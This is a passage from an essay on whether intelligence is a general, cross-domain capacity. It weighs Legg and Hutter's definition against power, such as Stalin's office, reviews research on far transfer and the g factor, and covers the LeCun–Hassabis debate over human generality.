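Several readers of Patel's essay objected to the claim about physicists. Charisma, ambition and a taste for risk also help people gain power, so the most powerful person need not be the cleverest, even if intelligence helps a great deal. One reader asked whether somebody with an IQ of 70 could become president. Another pointed out that no physicist has read all the books on every other subject. Physicists' careers are therefore weak evidence of what someone equally brilliant at everything could do, because a brilliant physicist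 may have only specific competence.

How much intelligence helps people gain power is a question of fact, but the claim about Stalin depends on what we count as part of his "ability".

### What the agent brings with it

The online post *"Intelligence" vs. other capabilities and resources* makes the same objection using money instead of political office. A gift of a billion dollars would greatly increase someone's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments, but nobody would say it had made the person more intelligent. Physical strength, good looks, charisma and powerful friends also help in many situations, and people don't usually call them intelligence.

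One reader replied that the post conflates two abilities. A billionaire can achieve many goals in one environment, the world where the billionaire owns the money. Legg and Hutter's measure is based on how well an agent does in many different environments, and the agent can't carry its money from one to the next.

The details of the measure support this reply. Legg and Hutter treat an agent only as a rule for choosing the next action, given everything that has happened so far. They allow the agent to be "a human pushing buttons on a keyboard". If Stalin took the test, he would sit at the keyboard like everybody else, without his secret police. One of the environments could simulate the Kremlin in 1935, but every other candidate would also start there, so having once held the office would not raise Stalin's score.

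The post's writer was only partly persuaded. A billion dollars would help almost anyone, in any job and any country, between 1900 and 2020, which is surely a wide range of environments. People usually count factual knowledge as part of intelligence, but knowing when each American president was born is rarely useful. Charisma and strength also seem to belong to a person as much as a good memory does. The reader answered that Legg and Hutter were evaluating learning algorithms. An algorithm can have social skills but not physical strength, which is a fact about the world the algorithm acts on. The reader conceded that this boundary is less clear when the agent is part of that world, as every person is.

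So Patel's objection fails against the formula, but it has some force against the sentence that people usually quote. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *A Collection of Definitions of Intelligence*, gave that sentence without the framework that separates the agent from its environment. Someone who has read only the sentence could reasonably think that becoming king makes a person more intelligent. The computer scientist John McCarthy avoided this problem by defining intelligence as "the computational part of the ability to achieve goals in the world", which excludes resources such as an army.

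The post suggests another way to distinguish intelligence from money and charisma. Intelligence helps people choose their plans as well as carry them out, while money and charisma mostly help with carrying them out. If a well-meaning charity has a harmful plan, more money lets it do more harm, but better judgement might lead it to change the plan. The distinction works less well for rulers, who can hire people to plan for them, though a ruler still needs some judgement to tell good planners from bad ones.

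Luck can also make success a poor guide to ability. In Legg and Hutter's example, a questioner lays twenty $10 notes on a table, points to each in turn and asks "Yes or no?" The player gets the note for saying yes. By the thirteenth note any sensible player will say yes, but this time the questioner shoots anyone who does. A player who wasn't intelligent enough to notice the pattern might say no and live. Legg and Hutter conclude that an intelligent agent takes the actions most likely to succeed given what it knows, and that a test should reward such choices on average. A political career happens only once, so luck can't be averaged out. Russia had many ambitious revolutionaries in 1917, and the fact that one of them ended up with supreme power is weak evidence that he was the cleverest.

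### Taking away the office

Patel compares rulers who have an office with physicists who don't. It would be fairer to take away the rulers' office, move everyone to an unfamiliar field and compare how well they do. Legg and Hutter describe a small version of this test. If the rules of chess changed, Garry Kasparov would still be a formidable player, but Deep Blue would be useless until people reprogrammed it.

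Stalin would do well in some fields even without his office, because his political skills were his own. He began with no office and rose by organising the Communist Party, controlling its appointments and outmanoeuvring better-known rivals such as Leon Trotsky. But those skills give us little reason to think that he would have made a good physicist or surgeon, so he looks like a very able specialist.

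How well he does depends on how much we take away. If he loses only the office, he still has his allies and his reputation. If he loses those too, he still knows a great deal about Russian politics, which would be of little use in Brazil. If he also loses his knowledge, we are testing only his capacity to learn, and a physicist who had forgotten all physics might not stand out either. We should let people keep their knowledge when comparing what they can do now, but choose fields where it doesn't help when comparing how well they could take up something new.

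We could compare people as if they had the same resources, instead of taking resources away. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* ends up with this kind of comparison rather than dividing by resources. For Stalin, it means asking how other people would have done in his office and circumstances. History occasionally offers something similar. From 1682 to 1696, Russia had two tsars at once, Peter the Great and his half-brother Ivan V. Peter went on to build a navy and remake the state, while Ivan, who was sickly, had almost no influence. Their shared title can't explain the difference, although Ivan's health explains part of it.

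The comparison applies to resources outside the agent, such as money and soldiers. Legg and Hutter warn against making a similar allowance for resources inside it. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, its smaller brain wouldn't make it more intelligent than the person. It is usually clear which resources are inside a person, but less clear which are inside an AI system. A developer may rent the computers that a system runs on, much as a ruler hires soldiers, but the system can't run or be tested without them.

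### What people could do if they tried

A commenter on Patel's essay rejected the definition for a different reason. According to the commenter, it absurdly implies that the only reason the physicist Edward Witten is not a world-class sprinter or novelist is that he was never interested enough to form goals in those fields.

The comment raises two problems. If we count only the goals that people actually pursue, we misjudge their ability in fields they never took up. Witten, for example, might have a gift for fiction that he has never used. Robert Sternberg's definition of intelligence as skill at attaining whatever one wants in life has this weakness, and it also favours people who want little. A hermit who wants a quiet hut and gets one has succeeded completely, while a physicist who wants to unify the laws of nature will probably fail.

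The obvious remedy is to take "ability" to mean what someone could do if they tried. In Legg and Hutter's test, the examiner sets the goal through the rewards, so what the agent wanted beforehand doesn't matter. *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* similarly says that something isn't highly intelligent if it couldn't build a wooden wagon "even if it wanted to, and had hands".

The other problem is that Witten would presumably not win an Olympic sprint however much he wanted to. The words "and had hands" help by setting aside the limits of the body, since running slowly doesn't make someone less intelligent. The novel is a harder case. Witten probably couldn't write a great one by Friday, and nobody knows whether he could after ten years of practice, so we have to say how long people may practise. Legg and Hutter observe that doing something difficult immediately is a matter of experience,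 while an agent with unlimited time might succeed just by trying one solution after another. They therefore associate intelligence with learning as quickly as the problem allows.

But understanding "ability" in this way doesn't separate intelligence from power. Stalin could have ordered an opera about beetles, whether or not he ever wanted one. To exclude his power, we also have to ignore what his office allowed him to do.

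### Power in many domains

Setting Stalin's office aside when judging his intelligence leaves open whether power is itself cross-domain. Money pays for surgery, lawsuits and bridges, and authority is at least as versatile. A commenter on *Economic Definition of Intelligence?* defined a resource as something that one can use for several goals, where spending it on one goal makes it unavailable for the others.

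In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) define power as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals, and they measure it for a position rather than a person. They assign random rewards to the situations an agent might be in, calculate what the best possible choices would earn from a given position, and average the result over many such assignments. Suppose every room in a building has a random reward between 0 and 1. A prisoner who can never leave one cell gets 0.5 on average. Someone who can choose between two rooms and stay in the better one gets 2/3. With n rooms the average is n/(n + 1), so a choice of nine rooms gives 0.9.

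Legg and Hutter evaluate one agent across many environments, while Turner and colleagues evaluate one position in a single environment across many goals. Turner and colleagues also assume that whoever holds the position makes perfect choices, so by their measure a foolish ruler and a brilliant one in the same position have the same power. A ruler's actual achievements depend on both the options the position offers and how well he chooses among them.

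Their measure depends on which goals we count, just as Legg and Hutter's depends on how we weight the environments. If the only goal we counted were sitting in the cell, the prisoner would have as much power as anyone could have. But Turner and colleagues prove that, in many environments, positions with more options score at least as high as those with fewer for most ways of distributing the rewards.

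Authority can even bring success in fields that a ruler doesn't understand. Stalin could not have designed an atomic bomb, but he put his security chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a project to build one. The physicist Igor Kurchatov led the scientific work, and the Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949. Stalin thus achieved a goal in nuclear physics that no physicist could have achieved alone.

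He could do this only because other people had the necessary knowledge or could acquire it. Spies had also obtained American designs. Napoleon had plenty of authority too, but nobody he could command knew that atoms have nuclei.

A ruler also needs to know what to ask for. One commenter on Patel's essay argued that a leader who knows little about physics and technology can't see what his authority makes possible. In 1942 the physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that Western journals had stopped publishing research on nuclear fission, and he wrote to Stalin to urge him to build a bomb. Stalin had the power to start a project, but it took a physicist's knowledge to recognise that the missing papers suggested secret weapons work.

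Rulers can also choose the wrong experts. Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and in 1948 Lysenko's supporters drove geneticists out of Soviet institutes. Stalin had as much authority over biologists as over physicists, but that authority did not get him sound biology. This may be partly because a failed bomb test would have been obvious, whereas officials could blame a bad harvest on the weather.

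To see how holding office affects a person's results, suppose a ruler, a physicist and a quick all-round learner each work on problems in physics, politics and farming, and we score their results out of 10. Whoever holds the office can call on experts who would score 8 in each field, and uses either the experts' work or his own, whichever is better. The numbers are invented, and each cell lists the scores for physics, politics and farming in that order.

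| Person | Without the office | With the office | Without the office, after five years of study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ruler | 1, 9, 2 | 8, 9, 8 | 2, 9, 3 |
| Physicist | 9, 1, 2 | 9, 8, 8 | 9, 2, 3 |
| Quick learner | 4, 4, 4 | 8, 8, 8 | 7, 7, 7 |

All three people average 4 without the office and score at least 8 in everything with it, so the ruler's wide success comes from the office and would pass to the next person who held it. Stalin looks like the most intelligent person only if we compare him in office with people who don't hold it.

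The scores with the office are probably too high, because they are right only if everyone can recognise good experts. A ruler who trusted someone like Lysenko might get 2 for farming instead of 8. The physicist's 8 for politics is also doubtful, because advisers who are much better at politics than the physicist may take the office for themselves.

### Breadth of use and breadth of origin

Power is broad because its holder can use it for many different goals, whereas general intelligence is broad because an agent that has it can develop new competence in many different fields. In the table, the office gives everyone power they can use for many goals, but only the learner becomes good at all three subjects through study.

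Power has at least as wide a range of uses as general intelligence. A ruler can have people working on a bomb, a canal and a harvest at the same time, while even the quickest learner has only one pair of hands and limited time. Some goals also need labour more than thought. One advantage of knowledge is that using it doesn't use it up. A government can't spend the same money on both a canal and a hospital, but an engineer who has learned to design canals can keep designing them.

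General intelligence can produce a broader range of new competence than power can. Rulers can get physicists trained by founding universities and paying for laboratories, but the students still have to do the learning. If nobody were able to learn physics, no budget could produce a physicist. Learners also need resources such as food, books, teachers and equipment. A brilliant woman alone on an island could not build a reactor, but she could learn to fish, and her talent for learning would still be useful after her rescue.

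The ability to learn is also useful in more places and periods than most kinds of power. The post about the billion dollars suggests that the money wouldn't help before about 1700, or probably after about 3000, whereas intelligence probably would. Stalin had little power in Brazil, but a quick learner could have moved there and learned Portuguese.

With people, the two kinds of breadth are often separate because one person gives the orders and others have the expertise. If we treat the whole Soviet state as a single agent, it has both, since it included Stalin and his physicists. Legg and Hutter's definition allows this because it doesn't specify what an agent is made of. It would also let us call Trevithick's Britain more intelligent than any of its inventors, which fits Patel's view that the cleverness of individuals shows up mainly in the success of their societies.

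A commenter on Patel's essay argued that people have to pool different talents to achieve anything complicated, so power goes to whoever is best placed to direct the others. But thousands of nearly identical copies of one AI system could each have a great physicist's understanding of theory and a politician's understanding of people, and they could cooperate without a ruler to bring them together. They would still need computers, money and machinery, which would at first belong to somebody else.

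## Does skill in one domain carry over to others in people?

In more than a century of research, psychologists have found very little far transfer, meaning that learning a skill in one domain rarely improves performance in a dissimilar one. They have also consistently found that people who score well on tests of one ability tend to score well on tests of others. These findings are compatible because the transfer experiments measure changes within a person, while the tests measure differences between people.

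### Early experiments

In 1901 many teachers believed that subjects such as Latin were worth learning because they trained the mind for everything else. In *The Influence of Improvement in One Mental Function*, Thorndike and Woodworth (1901) looked for this benefit in much simpler tasks. Five people practised marking every word on a page that contained both *e* and *s*. Before and after practising, they took tests on similar tasks, such as marking misspelled words or words with other pairs of letters. If practice had improved their attention to words in general, they should have gained about as much on the tests as on the practised task.

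They gained considerably less, and their speed improved more often than their accuracy. Accuracy improved most notably on the pairs *s* and *p*, and *e* and *r*, each of which shares a letter with the practised pair. Another participant spent about 250 minutes marking English verbs. His time fell from 617 seconds to 431, and his errors from 22 to 11. When he marked other parts of speech, he was only about 4% faster than before, and his errors rose from 15 to 50.

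These experiments were rough, with few participants and pages of unequal difficulty, and Thorndike and Woodworth claimed only to show general tendencies. They suggested that practice at one task helps with another only where the two share elements, such as looking for the same letter or moving one's eyes in the same way. This explanation still allows some skills to be useful almost everywhere. Reading, for example, helps lawyers, cooks and chemists because they all have to read.

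Chess is a more impressive example of a narrow skill. In *Perception in Chess* (1973), Chase and Simon showed a master, a strong amateur and a beginner positions from real games for five seconds, then asked them to rebuild the positions from memory. With about 25 pieces on the board, the master placed about 16 correctly, the amateur eight and the beginner four. When the researchers put the pieces on random squares, the master's advantage disappeared, and all three players did worse than the beginner had done with real positions.

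The master's memory was therefore not much better than anyone else's. Chase and Simon estimated that people can hold only about five items in mind at once, but for a master each item can be a familiar group of four or five pieces. Random boards contain few familiar groups.

That result, from a study of three people, was slightly overstated. *Recall of rapidly presented random chess positions is a function of skill* (Gobet and Simon, 1996) collected 13 experiments, and in 12 of them the strongest players remembered more of the random boards than the weakest did. The advantage was small. An extra 400 points on the Elo scale, which rates chess players, went with remembering about five more pieces on real positions but only one more on random ones. Someone who knows a huge number of patterns will occasionally find one on a random board by chance. *Experts' memory superiority for domain-specific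 random material generalizes across fields of expertise* (Sala and Gobet, 2016) found the same kind of advantage among experts in other fields.

### Chess, music and memory training

Chess players score about half a standard deviation higher than other people on tests of cognitive ability, equivalent to 7 or 8 points on most IQ tests. Clever people may be more likely to take up chess and keep playing, so this difference doesn't show that chess makes people cleverer. To test whether it does, researchers have to teach chess to one group and compare that group's scores with another's.

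*Does Far Transfer Exist?* (Sala and Gobet, 2017) combines the results of experiments in which children learned chess or music, or trained their working memory, the ability to hold information in mind while using it. Researchers compared these children with control groups on other cognitive and academic tests. A passive control group carries on as usual, while an active control group takes up a different new activity, so that its members also feel the excitement of something new and may also expect to improve. The table gives the differences between trained children and controls in standard deviations.

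| Training | All studies | Passive control group | Active control group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 0.34 | not reported separately | 0.10 (one study) |
| Music | 0.16 | 0.25 | 0.03 |
| Working memory | 0.12 | 0.18 | 0.05 |

On an IQ scale, 0.25 would be nearly four points and 0.03 less than half a point. Most of the apparent benefit of music lessons disappears when the other children also get something new to do. Chess has the highest overall figure, but it comes almost entirely from studies without an active control group. The Conversation's *Most people think playing chess makes you smarter* describes a 2017 trial with more than 4,000 children in England, which found no evidence that chess lessons affected their scores in mathematics, reading or science.

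Near transfer was much easier to find than far transfer. Working-memory training improved children's results on other memory tasks by about 0.45 standard deviations, whichever kind of control group the researchers used, but it didn't noticeably improve their reasoning or reading. In *The cognitive and academic benefits of Cogmed*, Aksayli, Sala and Gobet found similarly small, near-zero far transfer in 50 studies of a commercial memory-training programme.

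Sala, Aksayli and colleagues (2019), in *Near and Far Transfer in Cognitive Training*, tested whether the average effect hides differences between kinds of training that work and kinds that don't. They combined meta-analyses, which are statistical summaries of many studies. They included video games and games that involve physical exercise, and studied adults as well as children. Gobet and Sala (2022), in *Cognitive Training*, report that the average far-transfer effect was 0.12. It fell to zero when the researchers included only comparisons with active control groups and corrected for publication bias, which arises because journals prefer to publish positive results. The differences between kinds of training were no larger than one would expect by chance.

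Gobet and Sala conclude that far transfer doesn't exist, but other psychologists disagree. *Toward a Science of Effective Cognitive Training* calls the question "still hotly debated" and recommends studying why people respond differently to training. Gobet and Sala reply that if training helps some people and the average effect is zero, it must harm others, which seems unlikely.

Bigand and Tillmann (2021), in *Near and far transfer*, make a more specific objection about music. In some studies, the control group practised recognising the sounds in words, and then both groups were tested on that skill. Equal scores don't show that music lessons were useless, because the lessons might have helped as much as direct practice. Bigand and Tillmann removed 21 comparisons of this kind from a later analysis by Sala and Gobet, questioned how it had treated unusual results, and found an effect of 0.234.

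Their objection is reasonable, and the estimate of zero does depend partly on which comparisons researchers think are fair. But even an effect of 0.234 would be only about three and a half points on an IQ scale. That might be a good reason to offer music lessons, but it would not come close to making a good musician a good engineer.

Several newer studies also report benefits. *Effects of music training on executive functions in preschool children* (Lu, Shi and Musib, 2025) combined ten studies and found effects of 0.38 on inhibitory control, the ability to hold back an impulse, and 0.35 on working memory. Music classes often ask small children to wait for a cue and remember a sequence, so the skills trained may be closer to the skills tested than they seem. Pegoraro (2026) combined 43 studies of healthy older adults and found that cognitive training improved overall cognition by 0.26 (uncertainty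 range 0.08 to 0.44). This figure does not measure far transfer alone, because overall cognition includes abilities such as memory that many programmes train directly.

A trial with 89 schoolchildren shows how the disputed cases might fit the older theory. *Transfer Effects of Integrated Adaptive Working Memory Training in School-Age Children* (2026) reports that six sessions of memory training helped the children calculate exact answers but not estimate them. Exact calculation relies heavily on working memory because one has to remember the intermediate results. The researchers concluded that transfer depends on how much the trained ability overlaps with what the new task requires, much as Thorndike and Woodworth had thought.

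Most training programmes are short, but children go to school for years, which may have broader effects. In 2018 the psychologists Stuart Ritchie and Elliot Tucker-Drob estimated that an extra year of education raises IQ by one to five points. It isn't clear how much of this gain is an improvement in general ability and how much comes from vocabulary, arithmetic and other skills that the tests use directly.

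Experiments on transfer also usually measure how well people do at a new task straight away, not how quickly they could learn it. A musician who did no better than anyone else in a first Portuguese lesson might still improve faster because they had learned how to practise. The evidence against far transfer is therefore strongest for short training programmes and immediate results.

### The general factor

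By contrast, people with high scores on one mental test usually get high scores on others too. For example, someone's vocabulary score helps to predict their score on a test of arithmetic or of rotating shapes. Gottfredson (2011), in *Intelligence*, describes how the British psychologist Charles Spearman noticed this pattern about a century ago. Spearman invented factor analysis, a statistical method for finding what a set of correlated scores has in common, and used it to extract the g factor.

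In a varied set of tests, g typically accounts for 40 to 50% of the variance, the usual measure of how much people's scores differ. In a simplified case where every pair of tests has a correlation of 0.45 (0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one), a single factor could account for 45% of the variance. The rest would come from abilities that matter for only one test, and from luck and measurement error. In real data, some tests also share narrower abilities.

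The psychologist Louis Thurstone thought there were seven separate abilities, including verbal comprehension and spatial visualisation, but eventually accepted that g affected them all. Spearman in turn accepted that other abilities mattered besides g. In 1993 John B. Carroll combined their views in a huge reanalysis of earlier studies. He put g at the top, eight broad abilities below it, and dozens of narrower ones below those. An excellent engineer might have a high level of g, unusually good visual perception and years of training in technical drawing.

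The g factor describes how people differ. If everyone had the same ability to learn, there would be no differences for g to summarise, even if that ability were useful in every domain. The size of g therefore can't show how broad human intelligence is. Psychologists also calculate g from tests of things like vocabulary, reasoning and memory. These tests don't usually cover winning elections or running a secret police force, so a strong g factor doesn't show that people who are good at puzzles would also be good at these.

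### Test scores and job performance

Researchers can check whether g matters outside tests by looking at job performance. In 1998 the psychologists Frank Schmidt and John Hunter estimated a correlation of 0.51 between general ability and job performance. If both follow a bell curve, choosing the higher scorer of two random people would pick the better worker about 67% of the time, compared with 50% for a coin toss.

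In 2022 Paul Sackett and colleagues lowered the estimate to 0.31, which corresponds to about 60%. The disagreement is about how to account for applicants who weren't hired. A firm can observe the performance only of people who work there, and if it hired only high scorers, their scores won't differ much. This makes the correlation weaker among employees than among all applicants, so researchers adjust it upwards. Sackett and colleagues argued that researchers had often adjusted it too much in studies of existing employees. Employers hadn't used the test to choose these employees, so their scores probably varied almost as much as applicants' scores.

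Other psychologists, including In-Sue Oh and Deniz Ones, objected that employers may still have selected for ability indirectly. A firm that asks for a degree or holds difficult interviews will tend to hire people with higher test scores, even if none of them has taken the test. If so, leaving out the adjustment makes the correlation look too small. But an analysis by Sackett's group in 2024, using 113 studies from this century, produced an even lower estimate of 0.22. At that level, the higher scorer of two workers would be the better worker about 57% of the time.

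These estimates are all positive, and the same kind of test helps predict performance in many jobs, which is some evidence that it measures something useful across domains. Gottfredson thinks g is especially useful for complex tasks. She also says it doesn't correlate with conscientiousness, which has a big effect on whether people fulfil their potential. The measure of job performance is imperfect because it is often a supervisor's opinion. But if 0.22 or 0.31 is roughly right, most of the differences in job performance come from something other than general ability.

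### How abilities can correlate without transfer

Suppose Ana gains two points for every hour she practises a skill, and Ben gains one. Both start at zero, and playing chess doesn't improve their Portuguese. The table shows their scores after ten hours of practice in each skill, and what the scores would be with ten extra hours of chess.

| Person | Hours of chess | Hours of Portuguese | Chess score | Portuguese score |
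|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana | 10 | 10 | 20 | 20 |
| Ben | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Ana with extra chess | 20 | 10 | 40 | 20 |
| Ben with extra chess | 20 | 10 | 20 | 10 |

Without the extra chess, Ana is better than Ben at both skills. If a thousand people learned at different speeds and all practised for ten hours, their chess scores would predict their Portuguese scores perfectly. A psychologist who tested them would find a very strong general factor.

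Another psychologist might give extra chess lessons to a random half of them. The lessons would double their chess scores but not improve their Portuguese, so this psychologist would find no transfer. Both psychologists would be right. The two skills are correlated because the same people learn both quickly, not because one skill helps with the other.

The correlation would be weaker if people divided their time differently from one another. If Ana spent 16 hours on chess and four on Portuguese, she would score 32 in chess and 8 in Portuguese. If Ben did the opposite, he would score 4 in chess and 16 in Portuguese, which would make him better than Ana at Portuguese. If everybody learned equally fast, the correlation could be negative, as in the earlier example of surgery and sailing. A positive correlation suggests that differences in learning speed, or in something else that helps with both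 skills, are large enough to outweigh differences in how people divide their time.

Sala and colleagues similarly argue that people who excel in several fields acquire knowledge and process information faster, so they can become good at several things without much transfer between them. Gottfredson also accepts both findings, writing that narrow abilities "can be trained up but g apparently cannot". So intelligence could be a capacity to learn in many domains even if the skills people learn do not carry over between them. But Ana's single learning speed for everything is an assumption, and whether real people have one depends on what causes g.

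### Four explanations of g

Spearman thought that all tests draw on one underlying ability. Gottfredson takes a similar view, describing g as a skill at mentally manipulating information that helps people learn and solve problems in any domain. She points out that it correlates with brain features such as size and processing speed, and suggests that it reflects how efficiently the whole brain works. If this is right, intelligence is cross-domain in a strong sense, because increasing the underlying ability would make a person better at almost every kind of thinking. The failure of training to raise g doesn't refute this explanation, since an ability could be real and still be hard to change, as adult height is. But nobody has observed the ability directly, and other mechanisms can produce the same correlations.

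In 2006 Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed that abilities reinforce one another as children grow up. A child with a large vocabulary can follow harder explanations, which improves her reasoning, and better reasoning helps her work out the meaning of new words. Abilities that start out independent would then become correlated, even though no general ability causes them all.

The experiments don't rule out this explanation, because the transfer it requires can be very weak. Suppose there are ten abilities, each with its own independent starting strength, and every point of one ability adds 0.07 of a point to each of the others. Once these effects have finished building on one another, any two abilities will have a correlation of about 0.42. If a training programme improved one ability by 0.45 standard deviations, the direct effect on each of the others would be only about 0.03 standard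 deviations. An experiment lasting a few weeks would almost certainly miss it.

If g arises because abilities reinforce one another, cross-domain competence is a result of development. Someone who improved at one skill would eventually improve a little at many others, but only if those skills were connected and the effects had time to spread. We could not assume that another kind of mind had the same connections.

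Kristóf Kovács and Andrew Conway suggested in 2016 that different tests use overlapping processes. Verbal and spatial puzzles both require concentrating, remembering the goal and ignoring distractions, though each also needs more specialised processes. Somebody who can't keep the goal in mind will fail at both, however good they are with words or shapes. On this view, g is a summary of scores, not an ability people have.

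The breadth of intelligence would then depend on how many domains rely heavily on the shared processes. Difficult reasoning probably does, but a practised routine may not. Improving a process that most tests use should raise scores on most tests, so the failure of working-memory training to do this is a problem for the explanation. But the training may only teach people tricks for particular memory tasks and leave the process itself unchanged.

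Godfrey Thomson proposed the oldest alternative in 1916. He argued that the mind consists of many small elements and that each test draws on a sample of them. If there were 100 equally important elements whose strengths varied independently, and each test used 50 of them at random, any two tests would share about 25. Their scores would then have a correlation of about 0.5, even though the mind had no general ability.

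Thomson's explanation fits well with the weakness of transfer. Chess lessons might greatly strengthen a few elements, but another task that uses 50 elements would hardly benefit. Of the explanations, Thomson's gives the least support to the idea of intelligence as a single cross-domain capacity. A very intelligent person would have many strong elements, but these could include almost all of those needed for examinations and few of those needed to calm an angry crowd. One would have to test that person in each field to find out how broad their competence was.

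## Are people general learners or collections of specialised abilities?

The g factor only describes how people differ from one another, so it can't show how broad human intelligence is. To judge that breadth, we have to compare people with other species, especially chimpanzees, which are among our closest relatives.

### What people can learn and chimpanzees can't

*Is “general intelligence” a meaningful concept?*, part of the online supplement to Yudkowsky and Nate Soares's book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), argues that human minds are unusually versatile. A peregrine falcon can dive at 240 miles per hour and a sperm whale can swim miles below the surface, but people have flown faster and gone deeper in machines they built. Our distant ancestors rarely faced an engineering problem harder than making a spear, so natural selection can't have given them an instinct for building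 aircraft or submarines.

The argument for general intelligence starts from the fact that people do better than chimpanzees in an enormous number of fields, many of them only a few centuries old. Evolution had no time to supply a separate instinct for each. Yet human brains are only about three times as large as chimpanzees', and the two species share most of their DNA. It seems likely that a fairly small set of changes improved some abilities that all these fields use.

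Those shared abilities may be hard to notice. A ship's captain and a blacksmith both divide a long job into stages and correct their movements as they go, though their work would have seemed quite different to an ancient Greek. If human brains do these things better than chimpanzee brains, that would help explain why people are better at both trades.

The supplement recommends judging generality by how much something can learn, not by how much it knows. In its example, Alice and Beth each move to a new town. Alice memorises the way to the hardware store, the grocery store and her office, while Beth studies a map. Alice may be quicker on her three routes, but Beth can find her way anywhere in town, avoid rush-hour traffic or even plan the streets of another town.

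Yudkowsky and Soares also admit in their supplement that nobody has a mature theory of what generality is or how to measure it. The comparison with chimpanzees is therefore good evidence that a large difference exists, but it doesn't show which changes caused it. In debates about AI, people often argue by analogy that a superintelligence would be to us as we are to chimpanzees. The online post *Humans, chimpanzees and other animals* notes that Yudkowsky used this analogy against several of Chollet's arguments.

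### General or universal?

In December 2025 two leading AI researchers argued publicly about whether people have general intelligence. Yann LeCun, who was then leaving Meta, said on a podcast that general intelligence does not exist and that people only seem general to themselves. According to The Decoder's *Yann LeCun calls general intelligence "complete BS"*, Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, replied on X that LeCun was "just plain incorrect" and had confused general intelligence with universal intelligence.

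LeCun's main example was chess. He said people are terrible at it because they have too little memory to explore the possible moves. If each player has about 30 legal moves, looking three moves ahead for both sides means considering 729 million sequences. A computer can do this, but a person has to rely on recognising patterns.

*On the Differences between Human and Machine Intelligence* (Yampolskiy, 2021) quotes a more striking example that LeCun had given in 2019. About a million nerve fibres run from each eye to the brain. Suppose a surgeon cut them and reconnected them in a random but fixed order. The brain would receive the same information as before, but signals from neighbouring points in a scene would no longer arrive at neighbouring places. LeCun thinks nobody would learn to see as well with this wiring, even if they had the operation as a baby. A learning program that made no assumptions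 about which signals were neighbours would do equally well with either wiring.

Yampolskiy also quotes Chollet's observation that people are much worse at finding the longest route between a set of points than the shortest. On the longest route, they do worse than a simple rule that always goes to the farthest remaining point. Human learning evidently depends on assumptions that suit some problems and not others.

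Hassabis accepted that any finite system has to specialise to some extent, but argued that a brain could in principle learn anything computable given enough time, memory and data, much as a Turing machine (an idealised computer with unlimited memory) can run any program. He also thought it remarkable that people had invented chess, science and the Boeing 747 with brains that evolved for hunting and gathering.

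Taken literally, the claim about learning is too strong, because no program can learn everything computable. Suppose a program predicts each new digit in a sequence of zeros and ones. Somebody can write a second program that runs the first and outputs the opposite of each digit it predicts. The first program will then be wrong every time, no matter how much time and data it has. A program might still learn an enormous range of things.

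LeCun and his co-authors continued the argument in *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence* (Goldfeder, Wyder et al., 2026). They reply to Hassabis that real brains have limited memory, time and attention, so people can handle only a tiny fraction of possible problems. For example, ten on-off switches have 1,024 possible settings, and the number of rules that give a yes or no for each setting has 309 digits. A learner with 100 bits of memory can be in only about 10³⁰ states, so it can represent almost none of these rules.

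But nearly all of those rules are long lists with no pattern, which nobody would want to learn. The same calculation applies to every finite machine. It shows that none of them is universal, but it doesn't show how people compare with chimpanzees.

Goldfeder and colleagues also claim that Magnus Carlsen, the highest-rated chess player in history, is good at chess only by human standards, since computers easily beat him. Vinding (2020), in *Chimps, Humans, and AI*, uses chess to argue nearly the opposite. On the Elo scale, a beginner has about 300 points and Carlsen reached 2,882, while one estimate puts perfect play at around 3,600. If that estimate is right, Carlsen is much closer to the best possible player than to a beginner. Vinding adds that computers took more than four decades, and about a million times more computing power, to go from beating a novice to beating Kasparov.

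Elo points measure how often one player beats another, so they don't measure how far apart the two are in intelligence. There is also a limit to how well chess can be played, which may not be true of engineering or politics. Still, the comparison makes it hard to say that people are simply bad at chess, because study makes them far better at it, even though they remain far worse than the best machines.

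Some critics argue that human generality is nothing special, because no mind can solve every problem and minds differ only in how many they can solve. Defenders of general intelligence call this a continuum fallacy, the mistake of dismissing a difference because it is a matter of degree. Nobody can say exactly how many hairs a man must lose to be bald, but some men are clearly bald. Similarly, human generality can be partial and still be much greater than a chimpanzee's.

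The disagreement shrinks once we separate the different meanings of "general".

| What a "general" learner must be able to do | Do people qualify? |
|---|---|
| Learn anything computable, given unlimited time, memory and data (Hassabis) | Perhaps roughly, but nothing qualifies without exceptions |
| Learn anything that any other agent can learn (Yampolskiy) | No |
| Do well at all possible problems with limited resources (the standard that Goldfeder and colleagues apply to people) | No, and nothing else does |
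| Learn many fields that evolution did not prepare it for (If Anyone Builds It) | Yes |

LeCun's view of intelligence is close to the last of these. According to The Decoder's *Deepmind's Hassabis sees humanity in the foothills of the singularity*, he said in 2026 that real intelligence shows when someone solves new problems without prior training. Goldfeder and colleagues want researchers to aim for "superhuman adaptable intelligence", a system that can learn to beat people at anything they do and can also learn useful tasks that people can't do. They would measure it by how quickly it acquires new skills. They refuse to call such a system general, but most people who use the term "general intelligence" would say the system had it to an extraordinary degree.

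### Do specialists beat generalists?

Goldfeder and colleagues also make the factual claim that specialists will outperform generalists with the same resources. An animal that is fairly well suited to several habitats is rarely the best suited to any of them. In machine learning, training one network on several tasks can make it worse at each if the tasks compete for its capacity. They cite AlphaFold, DeepMind's system for predicting the shapes of proteins, as an example of what specialisation can achieve, and conclude that the same AI system should not also be used to fold laundry.

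Stuart Armstrong's *The metaphor/myth of general intelligence* (2014) raised a similar doubt. Armstrong pointed out that researchers had expected general intelligence since the 1950s but had kept succeeding with narrow systems, such as chess programs and self-driving cars. General-purpose language models have since weakened that evidence. He also asked whether a system that performs well in many domains might take a lot of resources to build, in which case it would compete poorly with specialists.

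To show how this could happen, Armstrong imagined minds with separate scores for social, spatial and scientific intelligence, and measured their power by multiplying the three scores together. Suppose that the following minds take equal effort to build:

| Social, spatial and scientific scores | Power |
|---|---|
| 10, 10, 10 | 1,000 |
| 20, 20, 5 | 2,000 |
| 100, 5, 5 | 2,500 |

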